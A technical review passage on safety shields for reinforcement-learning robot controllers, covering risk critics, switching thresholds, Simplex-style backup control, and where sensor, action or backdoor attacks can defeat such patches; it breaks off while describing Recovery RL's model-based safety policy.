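# Safety patches for reinforcement learning agents under adversarial attack

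## What a safety patch is and what it defends against

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score, and changes its behaviour to increase its total score. Engineers use the method for robots, vehicles and industrial controllers. A program that usually controls such a machine well can still crash it, and someone who tampers with the program's sensors or commands can cause a crash deliberately. A safety patch is an add-on that leaves the program's trained behaviour unchanged. It adds a second behaviour, trained only to avoid accidents, and a check that determines from moment to moment which of the two controls the machine. Shefin, Le and colleagues (2024) use "patch" in this sense in *xSRL*. They attack a trained program to find its weak points, then attach the protection without retraining the program. Control engineers have built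 similar systems for decades and often call them safety filters.

### Reward, cost and the function Q

In a simple example, a robot has to cross a room to a door without hitting the furniture. At each time step the robot is in a *state*: its position, speed and heading, together with the positions of the tables and chairs. The control program, or *agent*, selects an *action*, here a speed and a steering angle. The next state depends partly on chance, since wheels slip and people move. The agent also receives a *reward*, say 1 for reaching the door and 0 otherwise. The rule that maps states to actions is the *policy*, now usually a neural network. This set-up is a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A real robot receives only an *observation* of the state, such as a camera image or a set of laser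 distance readings, and the difference between the two becomes important once somebody attacks the sensors.

Training maximises the total reward over the whole crossing, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, so a door reached after 10 steps is worth about 0.35 and a door reached after 20 steps about 0.12. The shorter route wins without anyone having to mention routes. The action-value function Q applies the same sum to a single choice:

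$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\;a_0=a\,\right]$$

Q is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. The value at one step must equal the reward just received plus γ times the value at the next step, so a neural network can learn Q from experience by training to reduce any mismatch between the two. Such a network is called a *critic*. A safety patch relies on the critic to estimate an action's value before the agent takes it.

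So far nothing forbids collisions. The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but then the designer has to guess an exchange rate. Suppose the door earns 1, a collision costs 5 and standing still earns 0. Leaving discounting aside, a policy that maximises the total will attempt any crossing with a collision risk below one in six, which is probably not what the owner of the furniture had in mind. A *constrained* Markov decision process keeps two separate accounts, a reward for the task and a cost for safety violations, meaning entries into states that the designer has marked as unsafe. In the version that Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use, the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 everywhere else, and the episode ends at the first violation. The problem is then to find

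$$\max_{\pi}\; R^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}(s_0,a_0)\le\varepsilon$$

where $R^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted reward, $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is built like Q but sums future costs, and ε is the risk that the designer will tolerate. If costs carry no discount, $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is simply the probability of ever hitting anything. Shefin and colleagues allow any non-negative cost, so that a hard fall can count for more than a scrape. A network that learns $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is a *risk critic*.

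### One policy or two

There are two broad approaches to the constrained problem. One trains a single policy on reward and cost together, and the other trains a policy on reward alone and relies on something else to keep it safe. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose the second but grant that joint training is appealing for its generality and simplicity. Joint training also lets a policy learn about tables while it learns to reach the door, so it can steer wide of them from the start. A policy trained on reward alone heads straight for the corner of the table, and something else must stop it.

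Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that joint training leads to poor compromises because, while learning, the agent must try many things to get better at the task but few to stay safe. Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani (2023) make the same argument in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Both groups instead train a task policy for the reward alone and a separate safety policy only to avoid violations, so each can be trained with a standard algorithm.

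Engineers also separate the safety mechanism from the main controller to make it easier to verify. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that verifying a separate mechanism gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and need not be repeated each time the main controller changes. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

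For someone who already has a trained agent, the case for a separate safety policy is simpler, because joint training would mean starting again. Recovery RL suits that owner less well than AdvEx-RL, since its task policy keeps learning while the safety policy intervenes. In AdvEx-RL, Rahman and colleagues train the two policies completely independently, so the method can serve as what they call a safety firewall for any task policy. Separate policies can also deadlock, which a single policy cannot. For example, the safety policy backs the robot away from the table and the task policy drives it forward again, so the robot never reaches the door.

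### One time step of a patched agent

Suppose the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, can brake at up to 1 metre per second squared, and is 1.5 metres from a table ahead. Each time step lasts half a second.

1. The sensors deliver an observation.
2. The task policy proposes an action: keep going at the same speed, because the straight line to the door passes close to the table's corner.
3. The risk critic scores that action in that state. Say the score is 0.9.
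4. The shield compares the score with a threshold, say 0.3. A lower score would let the proposal through. At 0.9 the shield discards it and takes the safety policy's action, full braking.
5. The motors execute the command, the robot moves, and the cycle begins again.

As a formula, the executed action is

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a_{\text{task}})\le\varepsilon\\ a_{\text{safe}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

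The shield stepped in when the robot was still 1.5 metres from the table. Half a second later, the robot would have been 0.75 metres away and no policy could have prevented a collision, because stopping from 1.5 metres per second takes 1.125 metres at this braking power. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action that breaks no rule now can lead to states from which failure is certain. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that satisfy the safety constraints now from the smaller set in which the system can keep satisfying them. For a vehicle with unit braking power heading for an obstacle at distance d, the boundary of that smaller set is a speed of √(2d), so a shield has to act before the vehicle exceeds that speed.

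In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues call a shield "post-posed" when it comes after the agent's choice. Their alternative, a preemptive shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. Many safety filters in control engineering intervene less than either, changing the proposed command only as much as safety requires. When the danger has passed, control returns to the task policy. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) gives the decision module two jobs, switching to safety and switching back.

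### Where an attacker can enter

Surveys divide the attack surface in different ways. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) follows the steps of the agent-environment loop and omits rewards, since an agent needs them only in training. Neither survey includes the shield, though few things matter more for a patched agent than which side of the shield the attacker is on.

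| Entry point | Example | Can a patch counter it in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The camera image shows bare floor where a chair stands | Only if the patch has a trustworthy view of its own |
| Actions before the shield | Malware replaces the proposed command with full speed ahead | Yes |
| Actions after the shield | The shield passes "brake" and the motors receive "accelerate" | No |
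| Physical disturbances | Somebody shoves the robot or wets the floor | Yes, up to some strength |
| A hostile opponent | A second robot tries to force a collision | Yes, if the risk critic allows for one |
| Training data | A downloaded task policy contains a hidden trigger | Yes, unless the poison also reached the patch |

The most favourable case for a shield is an attack that changes the action before the shield checks it. The shield scores a command the same way whether it came from malware or from an honest mistake. Hobbs and colleagues describe the ideal as a filter whose output is always verifiably safe, which protects the system for all time regardless of the main controller. A learned risk critic's output is not verifiably safe, but the same reasoning applies.

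The patch cannot block a command that an attacker changes between the shield and the motors. The next check comes only after the false command has taken effect, and the safety policy cannot help because its own commands travel down the same wire. Very small changes are a partial exception. In an example from Schott and colleagues, a steering angle α becomes α + ε, and a designer can allow for a small ε, as for wind, by leaving enough distance from the furniture. Defending against outright replacement of commands depends on how the machine is built. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run the neural network in one compartment of a computer and put sensing, motor control, the safety monitor and the backup controller in another. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides one machine into isolated virtual ones, separates the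 two. Someone who takes over the network's compartment can then only submit bad proposals, which still have to pass the shield. Results on "action attacks" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the attacker changed commands before or after the shield.

This kind of isolation protects less against observation attacks, which change what the agent senses but not the true state. Nesti and colleagues mention printed patterns and 3D-printed objects that fool a network when placed in the scene, where the camera captures them like anything else. If the risk critic receives the same image as the task policy, both can make the same mistake, and the shield then allows a collision. A second kind of sensor may help. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) considers a mobile robot whose attacker can alter camera images but not laser readings. Under that assumption, a risk critic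 that used only the laser would still have correct information about the room.

Shoves and wet floors change the true state, and accurate sensors report the change, but there may no longer be a way to keep the robot safe. In the example above, halving the braking power doubles the stopping distance to 2.25 metres, so braking at 1.5 metres, which would have saved the robot, is now too late. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold once the real system differs enough from it, and they recommend including the uncertainty in the model from the start. A patch can guarantee safety only within the *robust safe set*, the states from which some policy can stay safe whatever the attacker does within stated limits.

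An adversary is harder to defend against than a fixed hazard because it can choose when to act. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a grid world in which an adversary chases the agent. The software models the chase as a game and computes, before any training, the lowest probability of capture the agent can ensure, whatever the adversary does. A risk critic trained around stationary obstacles has no built-in allowance for an adversary's worst-case behavior. Great skill at the task does not make up for this. *TrojanTO* (2025) cites a superhuman Go program that lost to adversarial policies, which are opponents trained to exploit it.

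Attacks on training data happen earliest and are usually the last to be noticed. *PNAct* (2025) describes the usual situation, in which a user outsources the training or downloads a finished policy, and the supplier has built in a backdoor. The policy behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a coloured patch in the image. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, the attacker poisons only a small fraction of the data and preserves normal task performance, so ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor. A shield can block an unsafe action proposed by a backdoored policy as it would any other unsafe action, but the user loses this protection if the risk critic and the safety policy came from the same supplier.

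Schott and colleagues are less enthusiastic about shields in general. They class them with methods for uncertainties that can be measured and hard-coded in advance, which suit well-controlled environments. That description fits shields computed from a hand-written model better than learned ones, but even learned shields need someone to mark the unsafe states beforehand. A patch defends against accidents, but it doesn't stop an attacker from sabotaging the task by making the robot drive in circles or deliver its parcel to the wrong door, because neither is a safety violation.

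### From backup controllers to learned shields

The two-controller design is older than deep learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, developed Simplex so that factories and armed forces could replace control software without stopping the system it controlled. In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members inserted arbitrary bugs into the control program, and by their account control could improve but not get worse. A version with three computers was meant to withstand even a malicious user with full administrator rights on one of them. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, summarised the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose elaborate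 main flight controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a second controller that uses control laws from the older 747. Simplex began as protection against mistakes, and *S3A* (2012) adapted it to defend against malware in the complex controller and had the decision module monitor the computer's own state as well as the physical system.

In the best-known rescue by such a system, a human pilot took the place of the task policy. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers had ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. This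 ranking makes sense given that a pilot told them a single false alarm would probably make pilots switch the system off.

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the idea to reinforcement learning as shielding. They credit Bloem and others with proposing to attach a shield to a running system. Their shield involves no learning. The designer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for three seconds", and supplies a coarse model of the environment. An algorithm then solves a game in which the environment tries to force a violation and the system tries to avoid one. The solution marks every state from which the environment could force a violation, so the shield makes a car heading for a cliff slow down long before the edge. The shield is correct if the model covers everything the real environment can do, and it interferes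 only when an action could endanger safety.

Later work drops that condition on the model. Rahman and colleagues object that nobody can know the environment fully at training time and that deliberate perturbations add behaviour no one modelled. Thananjeyan and colleagues want a method that works from camera images, for which an exact specification is often impossible to write. Both keep the shield but replace the solved game with a learned risk critic, an approach with roots in 2005 work by Geibel and Wysotzki, who used Q-learning to estimate risk. Model-based work continues. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three current designs from control engineering, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* generates the formal model automatically, so the user need not write one. A learned critic needs no such model, but it lacks the proof and can be wrong about precisely the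 states an attacker has reason to seek out.

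## Estimating risk and choosing the threshold for a switch

A risk critic must warn of a safety violation several steps ahead, but each step in its training data shows only whether a violation has happened. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) addressed this with SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), which uses a critic modeled on the Q-function of ordinary reinforcement learning. Recovery RL and several later patches use the same equation for their critics.

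### The risk critic's equation

As before, the cost $c_t$ is 1 if the state at step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends at the first violation. The risk of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and following policy π from then on is the expected sum of discounted costs:

$$Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,c_t+\gamma c_{t+1}+\gamma^2 c_{t+2}+\dots\right]$$

If $s_t$ is already unsafe, the episode is over and the sum is 1. If $s_t$ is safe, the first term is 0, and every later cost carries one more factor of γ than it would if the count began at the next step. The sum then equals γ times the risk at the next step. A single line covers both cases:

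$$Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

The factor $(1-c_t)$ is the departure from the usual equation for rewards. It removes everything after a violation.

Training makes a neural network $\hat Q_{\phi}$, with weights φ, obey this equation on recorded steps. For each record of a state, an action, a cost and a next state, the software works out the right-hand side and reduces the squared gap:

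$$J(\phi)=\tfrac12\Big(\hat Q_{\phi}(s_t,a_t)-\big(c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a_{t+1}\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q_{\bar\phi}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]\big)\Big)^2$$

Here $\hat Q_{\bar\phi}$ is a slowly updated copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting at every update. Suppose the robot was safe but moved closer to a table, and the copy scores the next step at 0.8. With γ at 0.9, the target is 0.72, so a network that predicted 0.3 learns to predict more. The higher prediction then raises the target for the step before, so high risk estimates spread back from the collision to the actions that led to it. The cost term is essential, because without it a network that always outputs zero would have zero loss. The loss printed by Shefin and colleagues omits this term, presumably by mistake.

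The undiscounted score is the probability of a violation because each run ends at the first one. The costs in a run sum to 1 if there is a violation and 0 otherwise, so the average sum is the share of runs with a violation. If runs continued after a violation, a robot that scraped along a table for ten steps would score 10. With graded costs, the score is an expected severity.

When γ is below 1, the score depends on both how likely a failure is and how soon it would happen. With γ = 0.9, a certain collision ten steps ahead scores 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, about the same as a 39% chance of a collision at the next step. Srinivasan and colleagues use the discount to limit how far back a failure affects the scores of earlier states. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted critics trained with different discounts and found that a higher γ made estimated risk rise more gradually near obstacles. When γ was too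 high, estimated risk spread across the whole map, making safe states hard to distinguish from unsafe ones.

### Who controls the robot next

The risk of an action depends on the policy π followed afterwards. Patch designers have made four different choices of π.

Thananjeyan and colleagues estimate risk for the patched agent itself, the task policy with the shield and safety policy attached, because the shield checks every action the task policy proposes. SQRL does nearly the same, but it has no separate safety policy. It draws several actions from its one policy, discards those above the risk threshold, and takes the least risky if none remains. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that if the records come partly from a poor early policy, a cautious action can look dangerous because risky ones followed it. They therefore train the critic on the behaviour of the policy that the critic already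 restrains.

Shefin and colleagues instead use a critic that estimates what happens if the task policy continues alone. The critic needs only recordings of the finished agent, not access to its inner workings, so it suits an owner who bought the agent from someone else. Its estimates also include accidents that the shield would prevent.

In AdvEx-RL, Rahman and colleagues train an adversary to cause violations and reuse its critic to score risk, so the score estimates the cost if that adversary takes over. Their training adds a bonus for varied behaviour, so the score is not purely an expected cost. They also assume the adversary is optimal, but if it never discovered some way of crashing, its critic can score the approach to that crash as safe.

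The most recent of the four choices, used in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), is to estimate the probability of a violation if the safety policy takes over after the proposed action.

These scores can differ widely. Suppose an action carries a robot onto a narrow ledge. On the next step, the robot would fall with probability 1 under an adversary, 0.2 under the task policy and 0.01 under the safety policy. If it survives that step, it is safe from then on. The discount is 0.9, and the cost applies on the step that enters the unsafe state, as in RECREG. Recovery RL counts the cost one step later, which would multiply every score by another 0.9 without changing any of the decisions.

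| Who acts on the ledge | Score | Switch at threshold 0.1? | Score if the safety policy falls half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary, as in AdvEx-RL | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 |
| Task policy, as in xSRL | 0.18 | Yes | 0.18 |
| Safety policy, as in RECREG | 0.009 | No | 0.45 |

Recovery RL uses the patched agent's score, which depends on what the shield will do on the ledge. The task policy's next step there scores 0.2, above the threshold, so the shield would switch to the safety policy, and stepping onto the ledge would also score 0.009 by this measure. The two scores differ when the task policy keeps taking small risks that the shield allows, because only the patched agent's score includes those risks.

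The last column describes a second ledge, with ice that the safety policy handles badly. The adversary's critic gives both ledges 0.9, although rescue is almost certain on the first and has only an even chance on the second. The task policy's critic also scores them equally, and only the third row differs. On the icy ledge, handing over to the safety policy raises the chance of a fall from 0.2 to 0.5, so the shield should stop the robot before it steps onto that ledge.

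If the attacker can only alter proposals before they reach the shield, it cannot stop the safety policy from taking over at the next step, so RECREG's estimate is the relevant one. That estimate is too optimistic if the attacker can also shove the robot, because the 0.01 came from a ledge without shoves. A later section covers critics that account for the safety policy and an attacker acting at the same time. If the adversary is optimal, a low score from its critic means that no one in control of the robot could cause a violation soon.

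That assurance can make the critic too cautious, because an adversary can force a collision with a table from almost anywhere in a furnished room. Without a discount, nearly every state would score 1. With γ at 0.9, a collision that the adversary can force on its nth step scores 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, so a threshold of 0.1 triggers a switch whenever the nearest table is within 22 steps. At half a second per step, that is 11 seconds, which would leave the task policy little room to work in. A threshold of 0.8 shortens the distance to three steps. A threshold chosen for one type of critic therefore doesn't carry over to another, even when both give scores between 0 and 1.

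### Safe sets and a budget for risk

For each action a and tolerance ε, Goodall and Belardinelli define a safe set. It contains the states in which taking a and then following the safety policy leads to a violation with probability below ε:

$$S(\pi_{\text{safe}},a,\varepsilon)=\{\,s:\;\mathbb{P}^{a}_{\pi_{\text{safe}}}(\text{violation from }s)<\varepsilon\,\}$$

The score is undiscounted, so it is a true probability and a late violation counts as much as an early one. The best possible safety policy yields the largest safe set, and any weaker policy yields a subset of it. Given a model of the environment, software can compute the probability exactly. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* does this in a grid with a slippery cliff, where the shield uses the lowest achievable probability of ever sliding into lava.

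Goodall and Belardinelli object that Recovery RL's critic intervenes too often, because its scores include the task policy's future risks and can therefore rule out actions from which the safety policy could recover. The ledge example illustrates this reasoning, but their measurements are less conclusive. They describe the critic in one place as following the patched agent and in another as following the task policy, so it is unclear which version they compared. RECREG itself met the required probability of safety in almost all of their small test environments and missed it mainly in the larger ones.

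Scoring actions by what the safety policy could do next can underestimate the total risk. The score measures the risk of taking one action and then following the safety policy for the rest of the run, but the real agent soon returns to the task policy and takes another risk. Suppose every proposed action carries a 1% chance of immediate disaster and the threshold is 5%. The shield allows them all, and over 100 steps the chance of disaster reaches 63%. Recovery RL's score avoids this problem in principle because it covers the whole remaining run.

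RECREG's remedy is a budget. Each step t gets its own tolerance $\varepsilon_t$, and the tolerances together may not exceed the total:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\varepsilon_t\le\varepsilon$$

Splitting a total risk of 5% equally over 100 steps allows 0.05% per step. For tasks with no fixed end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest shares that shrink with the square of the step number, such as about 3% for the first step and 0.03% for the tenth. They prove that the total then bounds the probability of a violation, provided that the starting states are safe enough under the safety policy and that the shield correctly judges which states belong to the safe set. The proof holds for any task policy, including one controlled by an attacker. The second condition is the weak point. In environments too large for tables, the shield averages outcomes simulated with a learned model, so the bound depends on the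 model's accuracy.

Equal shares make the shield very cautious, so Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a running budget from which they subtract only the immediate risk of each step. Subtracting the whole future risk at each step would count the same danger repeatedly. A designer can also choose the tolerances freely, but then loses the guarantee.

### Measuring the smallest margin

The critics so far add up costs, and a run that misses the table by a centimetre adds nothing to the sum. Reachability critics, which come from control engineering, record how close the robot gets. Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, trained one for a simulated racing car that steers by camera. The starting point is a signed distance $l(s)$ in state s, positive on the road and negative off it. The value of a state is the smallest distance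 that will occur if the best available driver takes over now:

$$V(s)=\max_{\text{controls}}\;\min_{t}\;l(s_t)$$

Higher values are safer here, and the shield steps in when the value is too low. The braking robot of the previous section is 1.5 metres from a table and needs 1.125 metres to stop. If it brakes now, its smallest margin is 0.375 metres. If it waits one more step, the margin falls to minus 0.375 metres. The negative margin means that braking after the proposed step would be too late to avoid the table.

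Chen and colleagues train the critic with a discounted version of this rule, which they adapted from earlier work by Fisac and others:

$$Q_{\text{margin}}(s,a)=\gamma\,\min\{\,Q_{\text{margin}}(s',a'),\;l(s)\,\}+(1-\gamma)\,l(s)$$

where s′ is the next state and a′ the safety policy's choice there. The minimum replaces the sum. Like RECREG's critic, this one describes what the safety policy could achieve and ignores the task policy. RECREG's model-free version also resembles it in form: at each step it takes the larger of the current cost and the later score instead of adding them. A smallest margin is awkward for chance events, though. On the first ledge the outcome is a 1% fall, and no single distance expresses that well.

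To compare learning rules, Chen and colleagues chose two problems in which the truly safe states can be derived mathematically. In one, a controller sets the acceleration of a particle that must stay between two points on a line. In the other, a simplified car moving at constant speed must steer to reach a circle. They used each rule to train a critic on the same random actions, then measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen safe state as safer than a randomly chosen unsafe one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

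The reachability rule came close to 1 on both problems and varied little over five runs. SQRL's rule did reasonably well on the particle but not on the car. A deliberately pessimistic variant, from work on "conservative safety critics", did worse than SQRL's throughout. Chen and colleagues note that the reachability critic was given distances, whereas the others were told only whether a failure had occurred. This weakens the comparison considerably, because part of the reachability rule's lead must come from the extra information. They reply that a car can measure its distance from an obstacle without hitting it. Many robots can do the same, but not every violation a designer might mark can be measured this way.

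AUROC also doesn't reflect the choice of threshold, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Chen and colleagues chose it partly for that reason. In theory, the threshold for SQRL's critic in these problems should be zero, but the critic's measured performance varied considerably with the threshold they used.

### Setting the threshold

Designers usually choose the threshold with a sensitivity test. They run the patched agent at several thresholds, count violations and finished tasks, and pick a value that does well on both. Rahman and colleagues and Shefin and colleagues both set theirs this way and say that the right value depends on the environment. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned only the threshold and the discount, and found relatively few violations over a range of thresholds on a task of pulling a block from a cluster. Srinivasan and colleagues tune the threshold in a practice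 environment, because trying bad thresholds on the real task would be unsafe. The designer should also repeat the test under attack, because an attacker drives the agent into states that it doesn't meet in an ordinary test.

Srinivasan and colleagues also show that the threshold can change the route an agent takes. In their simulation, a narrow bridge runs between two pits of lava, and a longer path goes around them. The agent took the longer path when the threshold was 0.05, but at 0.2 it crossed the bridge, even though random noise disturbed its movements.

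The threshold is easier to picture with a reachability critic because it is a distance. Chen and colleagues gave their learned critic a margin of 3 metres to allow for the size of the car. A simpler critic, calculated from a basic model of the vehicle, needed a larger margin. With the margin set at 4.2 metres, its safety controller enabled a driver that chose actions at random to complete over 80% of a lap, compared with 0.5% without the controller.

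The right threshold depends on how much harm missed alarms and false alarms do. A missed alarm can destroy a robot or injure someone. A false alarm delays the task, and enough of them can stall it. The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the length of the task. If a shield wrongly fires on 1% of steps and errors are independent, a 300-step task has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm.

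Suppose a violation costs L and an interruption costs k. Let p be the chance of a violation if the proposed action goes ahead, and q the chance if the safety policy takes over now. Switching pays when

$$(p-q)\,L>k$$

If L is 20, k is 1 and the safety policy never fails, the threshold for p is 0.05. On the first ledge, p is 0.2 and q is 0.01, so a switch is clearly worth it. On the icy ledge, q is 0.5, and no value of L justifies a switch. None of the switching rules above calculates the difference between p and q. Each compares a single score with a fixed number, which works as long as the safety policy is good wherever the shield switches to it. Results from Recovery RL suggest that the safety policy is often weaker than the critic, because in most of the tasks, violations happened after the critic had detected the risk and the safety policy had taken control.

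A threshold can also change during operation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning In Black-Box Environments Via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) presents ADVICE, a shield that adjusts how cautious it is while an agent learns. It uses a neural network instead of the kind of critic described above. The network learns to place safe state-action pairs near one another and unsafe ones elsewhere. When the agent proposes an action, the shield finds the nearest recorded examples, up to a fixed number $K^{\max}$, and allows the action if at least K of them are safe.

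After each episode, ADVICE compares the recent share of episodes that ended in a violation, $\mu_r$, with the share over a longer period, $\mu_d$. K rises by one if $\mu_r$ is more than one standard deviation above $\mu_d$ and drops by one if it is more than one standard deviation below, but K never goes below half of $K^{\max}$. Bethell and colleagues report that ADVICE led to roughly half as many violations during training as competing methods.

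The printed rule has an odd property. Its standard deviation is

$$\sigma_d=\sqrt{\mu_d(1-\mu_d)}$$

which is the spread of a single episode's outcome and so very wide. If 10% of episodes in the longer period ended in a violation, σ is 0.3, and K rises only once the recent rate passes 40%. For K to fall, the recent rate would have to drop below minus 20%. The same arithmetic shows that K can fall only when more than half of the episodes in the longer period ended in violations, and can rise only when fewer than half did. Dividing σ by the square root of the number of recent episodes would make the rule far more responsive.

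ADVICE has other weaknesses as a defence. It labels an action unsafe only if the next state is a violation, so the braking robot's fatal decision, taken one step earlier, is never labelled unsafe. When ADVICE finds no safe alternative, it allows the original action, whereas SQRL would choose the least risky one. An adaptive threshold also responds to an attack only after the damage is done, because K changes at the end of an episode.

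### When the critic lacks data

Any of these critics can give confident but wrong estimates for states unlike those in its training data. The safety argument for SQRL assumes that the training data cover every state and action met later, and an attacker has a strong incentive to break that assumption. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) therefore adds a second test. Its shield switches if the risk is high or if the critic has too little evidence for its estimate (high epistemic uncertainty).

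SEVI's critic outputs four numbers for each state and action. The first, m, converts to a risk between 0 and 1. The others, ν, α and β, describe how far to trust it:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The number ν works much like a count of the observations behind the estimate. With α at 3 and β at 1, the uncertainty is 0.05 when ν is 10 and 1 when ν is 0.5. During training, a penalty grows with both the error and the evidence the network assigns to its estimate, so confident errors are penalized most. The common alternative is to train several critics and measure how much their estimates differ. In simulation, that took 7 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1 for SEVI.

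Shithil and Liu set both thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed trial runs. The risk threshold was 0.44 for pulling a block from a stack, 0.61 for carrying a nut to a peg, and 0.65 for plugging in a USB connector with a real robot arm. Moving both thresholds up or down by 20% changed the success rate by less than 10%. They do not report how this affected the unsafe events that the thresholds are meant to prevent.

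They also measured how often each critic erred over whole runs. The comparison critic, modeled on SQRL, estimates only risk. The changed conditions included altered scenes, distracting objects and different cable layouts.

| Task | Conditions | SQRL-style: missed / false alarms | SEVI: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Familiar | 23% / 7% | 8% / 6% |
| Block | Changed | 39% / 29% | 27% / 12% |
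| Nut | Familiar | 77% / 19% | 34% / 17% |
| Nut | Changed | 62% / 41% | 52% / 17% |
| USB | Familiar | 42% / 19% | 18% / 14% |
| USB | Changed | 49% / 35% | 43% / 9% |

SEVI did better in every row, but under changed conditions it still missed between a quarter and a half of the failing runs. On the nut and USB tasks, its advantage under those conditions came mostly from fewer false alarms.

In training on the robot arm, SEVI's improvement over the SQRL-style critic came from the uncertainty test, and its risk scores by themselves were no better. Over three hours of practice with the USB connector, unsafe events averaged 35 with the SQRL-style critic, 32 with SEVI's critic using risk alone, and 15 with risk and uncertainty together. The final success rate was 83% with both tests and 66% with risk alone. On the block task, there were 220 unsafe events with the SQRL-style critic, 234 with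 SEVI's risk-only version, and 154 with the full version. The risk test still helped. Across the three tasks, using both tests led to 31% fewer unsafe events than using uncertainty alone.

Shithil and Liu claim no guarantee against violations. Their changed conditions were incidental differences in layout, and nobody searched for the critic's blind spots. An attacker who can alter what the critic senses might make a dangerous state look both safe and familiar, so that neither test would trigger the switch. Unfamiliar states are also a problem after the switch. SEVI's safety policy learned from 150 to 200 human demonstrations per task, recorded near known failures, and a state that is new to the critic may well be new to the safety policy too.

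## Learning the safety policy from recorded failures

If a safety policy learns only on the job, the robot has to hit tables before it learns to avoid them. Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, reduces this damage by first training the risk critic and the safety policy, which they call the recovery policy, on recorded steps that include violations. The task policy starts to practise only after this training. The recordings don't have to show anyone completing the task, so they can come from other tasks in the same surroundings or from a script that makes the robot fail while a person watches.

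### Collecting failures and training on them

Thananjeyan and colleagues used scripts to collect the recordings. For navigation tasks, the script put the robot somewhere in the environment and drove it towards the nearest obstacle. In another task, a simulated arm had to pull a red block out of a cluster without tipping any block by 15 degrees or more. The script steered the gripper towards the red block and added random noise once it was close, which made toppling likely. Each set of recordings held 6,000 to 20,000 steps, and 2% to 17% of those steps contained a violation.

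The critic learns from these steps using the equation in the previous section. The software trains two copies of the critic and uses the higher of their risk scores, so that errors tend towards caution. The safety policy trains on the same recordings and learns to choose actions that the critic scores as low-risk.

The robot then begins practicing the task, and the shield checks every proposed action. The software keeps two records of each step. The critic and the safety policy learn from one, which contains the action the robot executed, the next state and whether there was a violation. The task policy learns from the other, which contains the action it proposed, the reward and the next state. Because the critic and the safety policy keep learning, they can correct mistakes left over from the first stage.

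### Two ways to find a safe action

Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions of the safety policy. The model-free version is a neural network that outputs an action directly. Its training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the critic's score for that action:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\hat Q_{\text{risk}}(s,\pi_{\theta}(s))\right]$$

Suppose the robot is near a table and the network steers straight ahead. If the critic's score falls as the steering angle moves to the left, the update makes the network steer a little further left the next time the robot is in a similar state. This is gradient descent on the critic's score. It doesn't require a model of how the robot moves, but if the critic wrongly gives an action a very low score, training pushes the safety policy towards that action.

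The model-based version also learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. When the shield calls on it, it searches for a sequence of actions with a low total risk along the predicted path:

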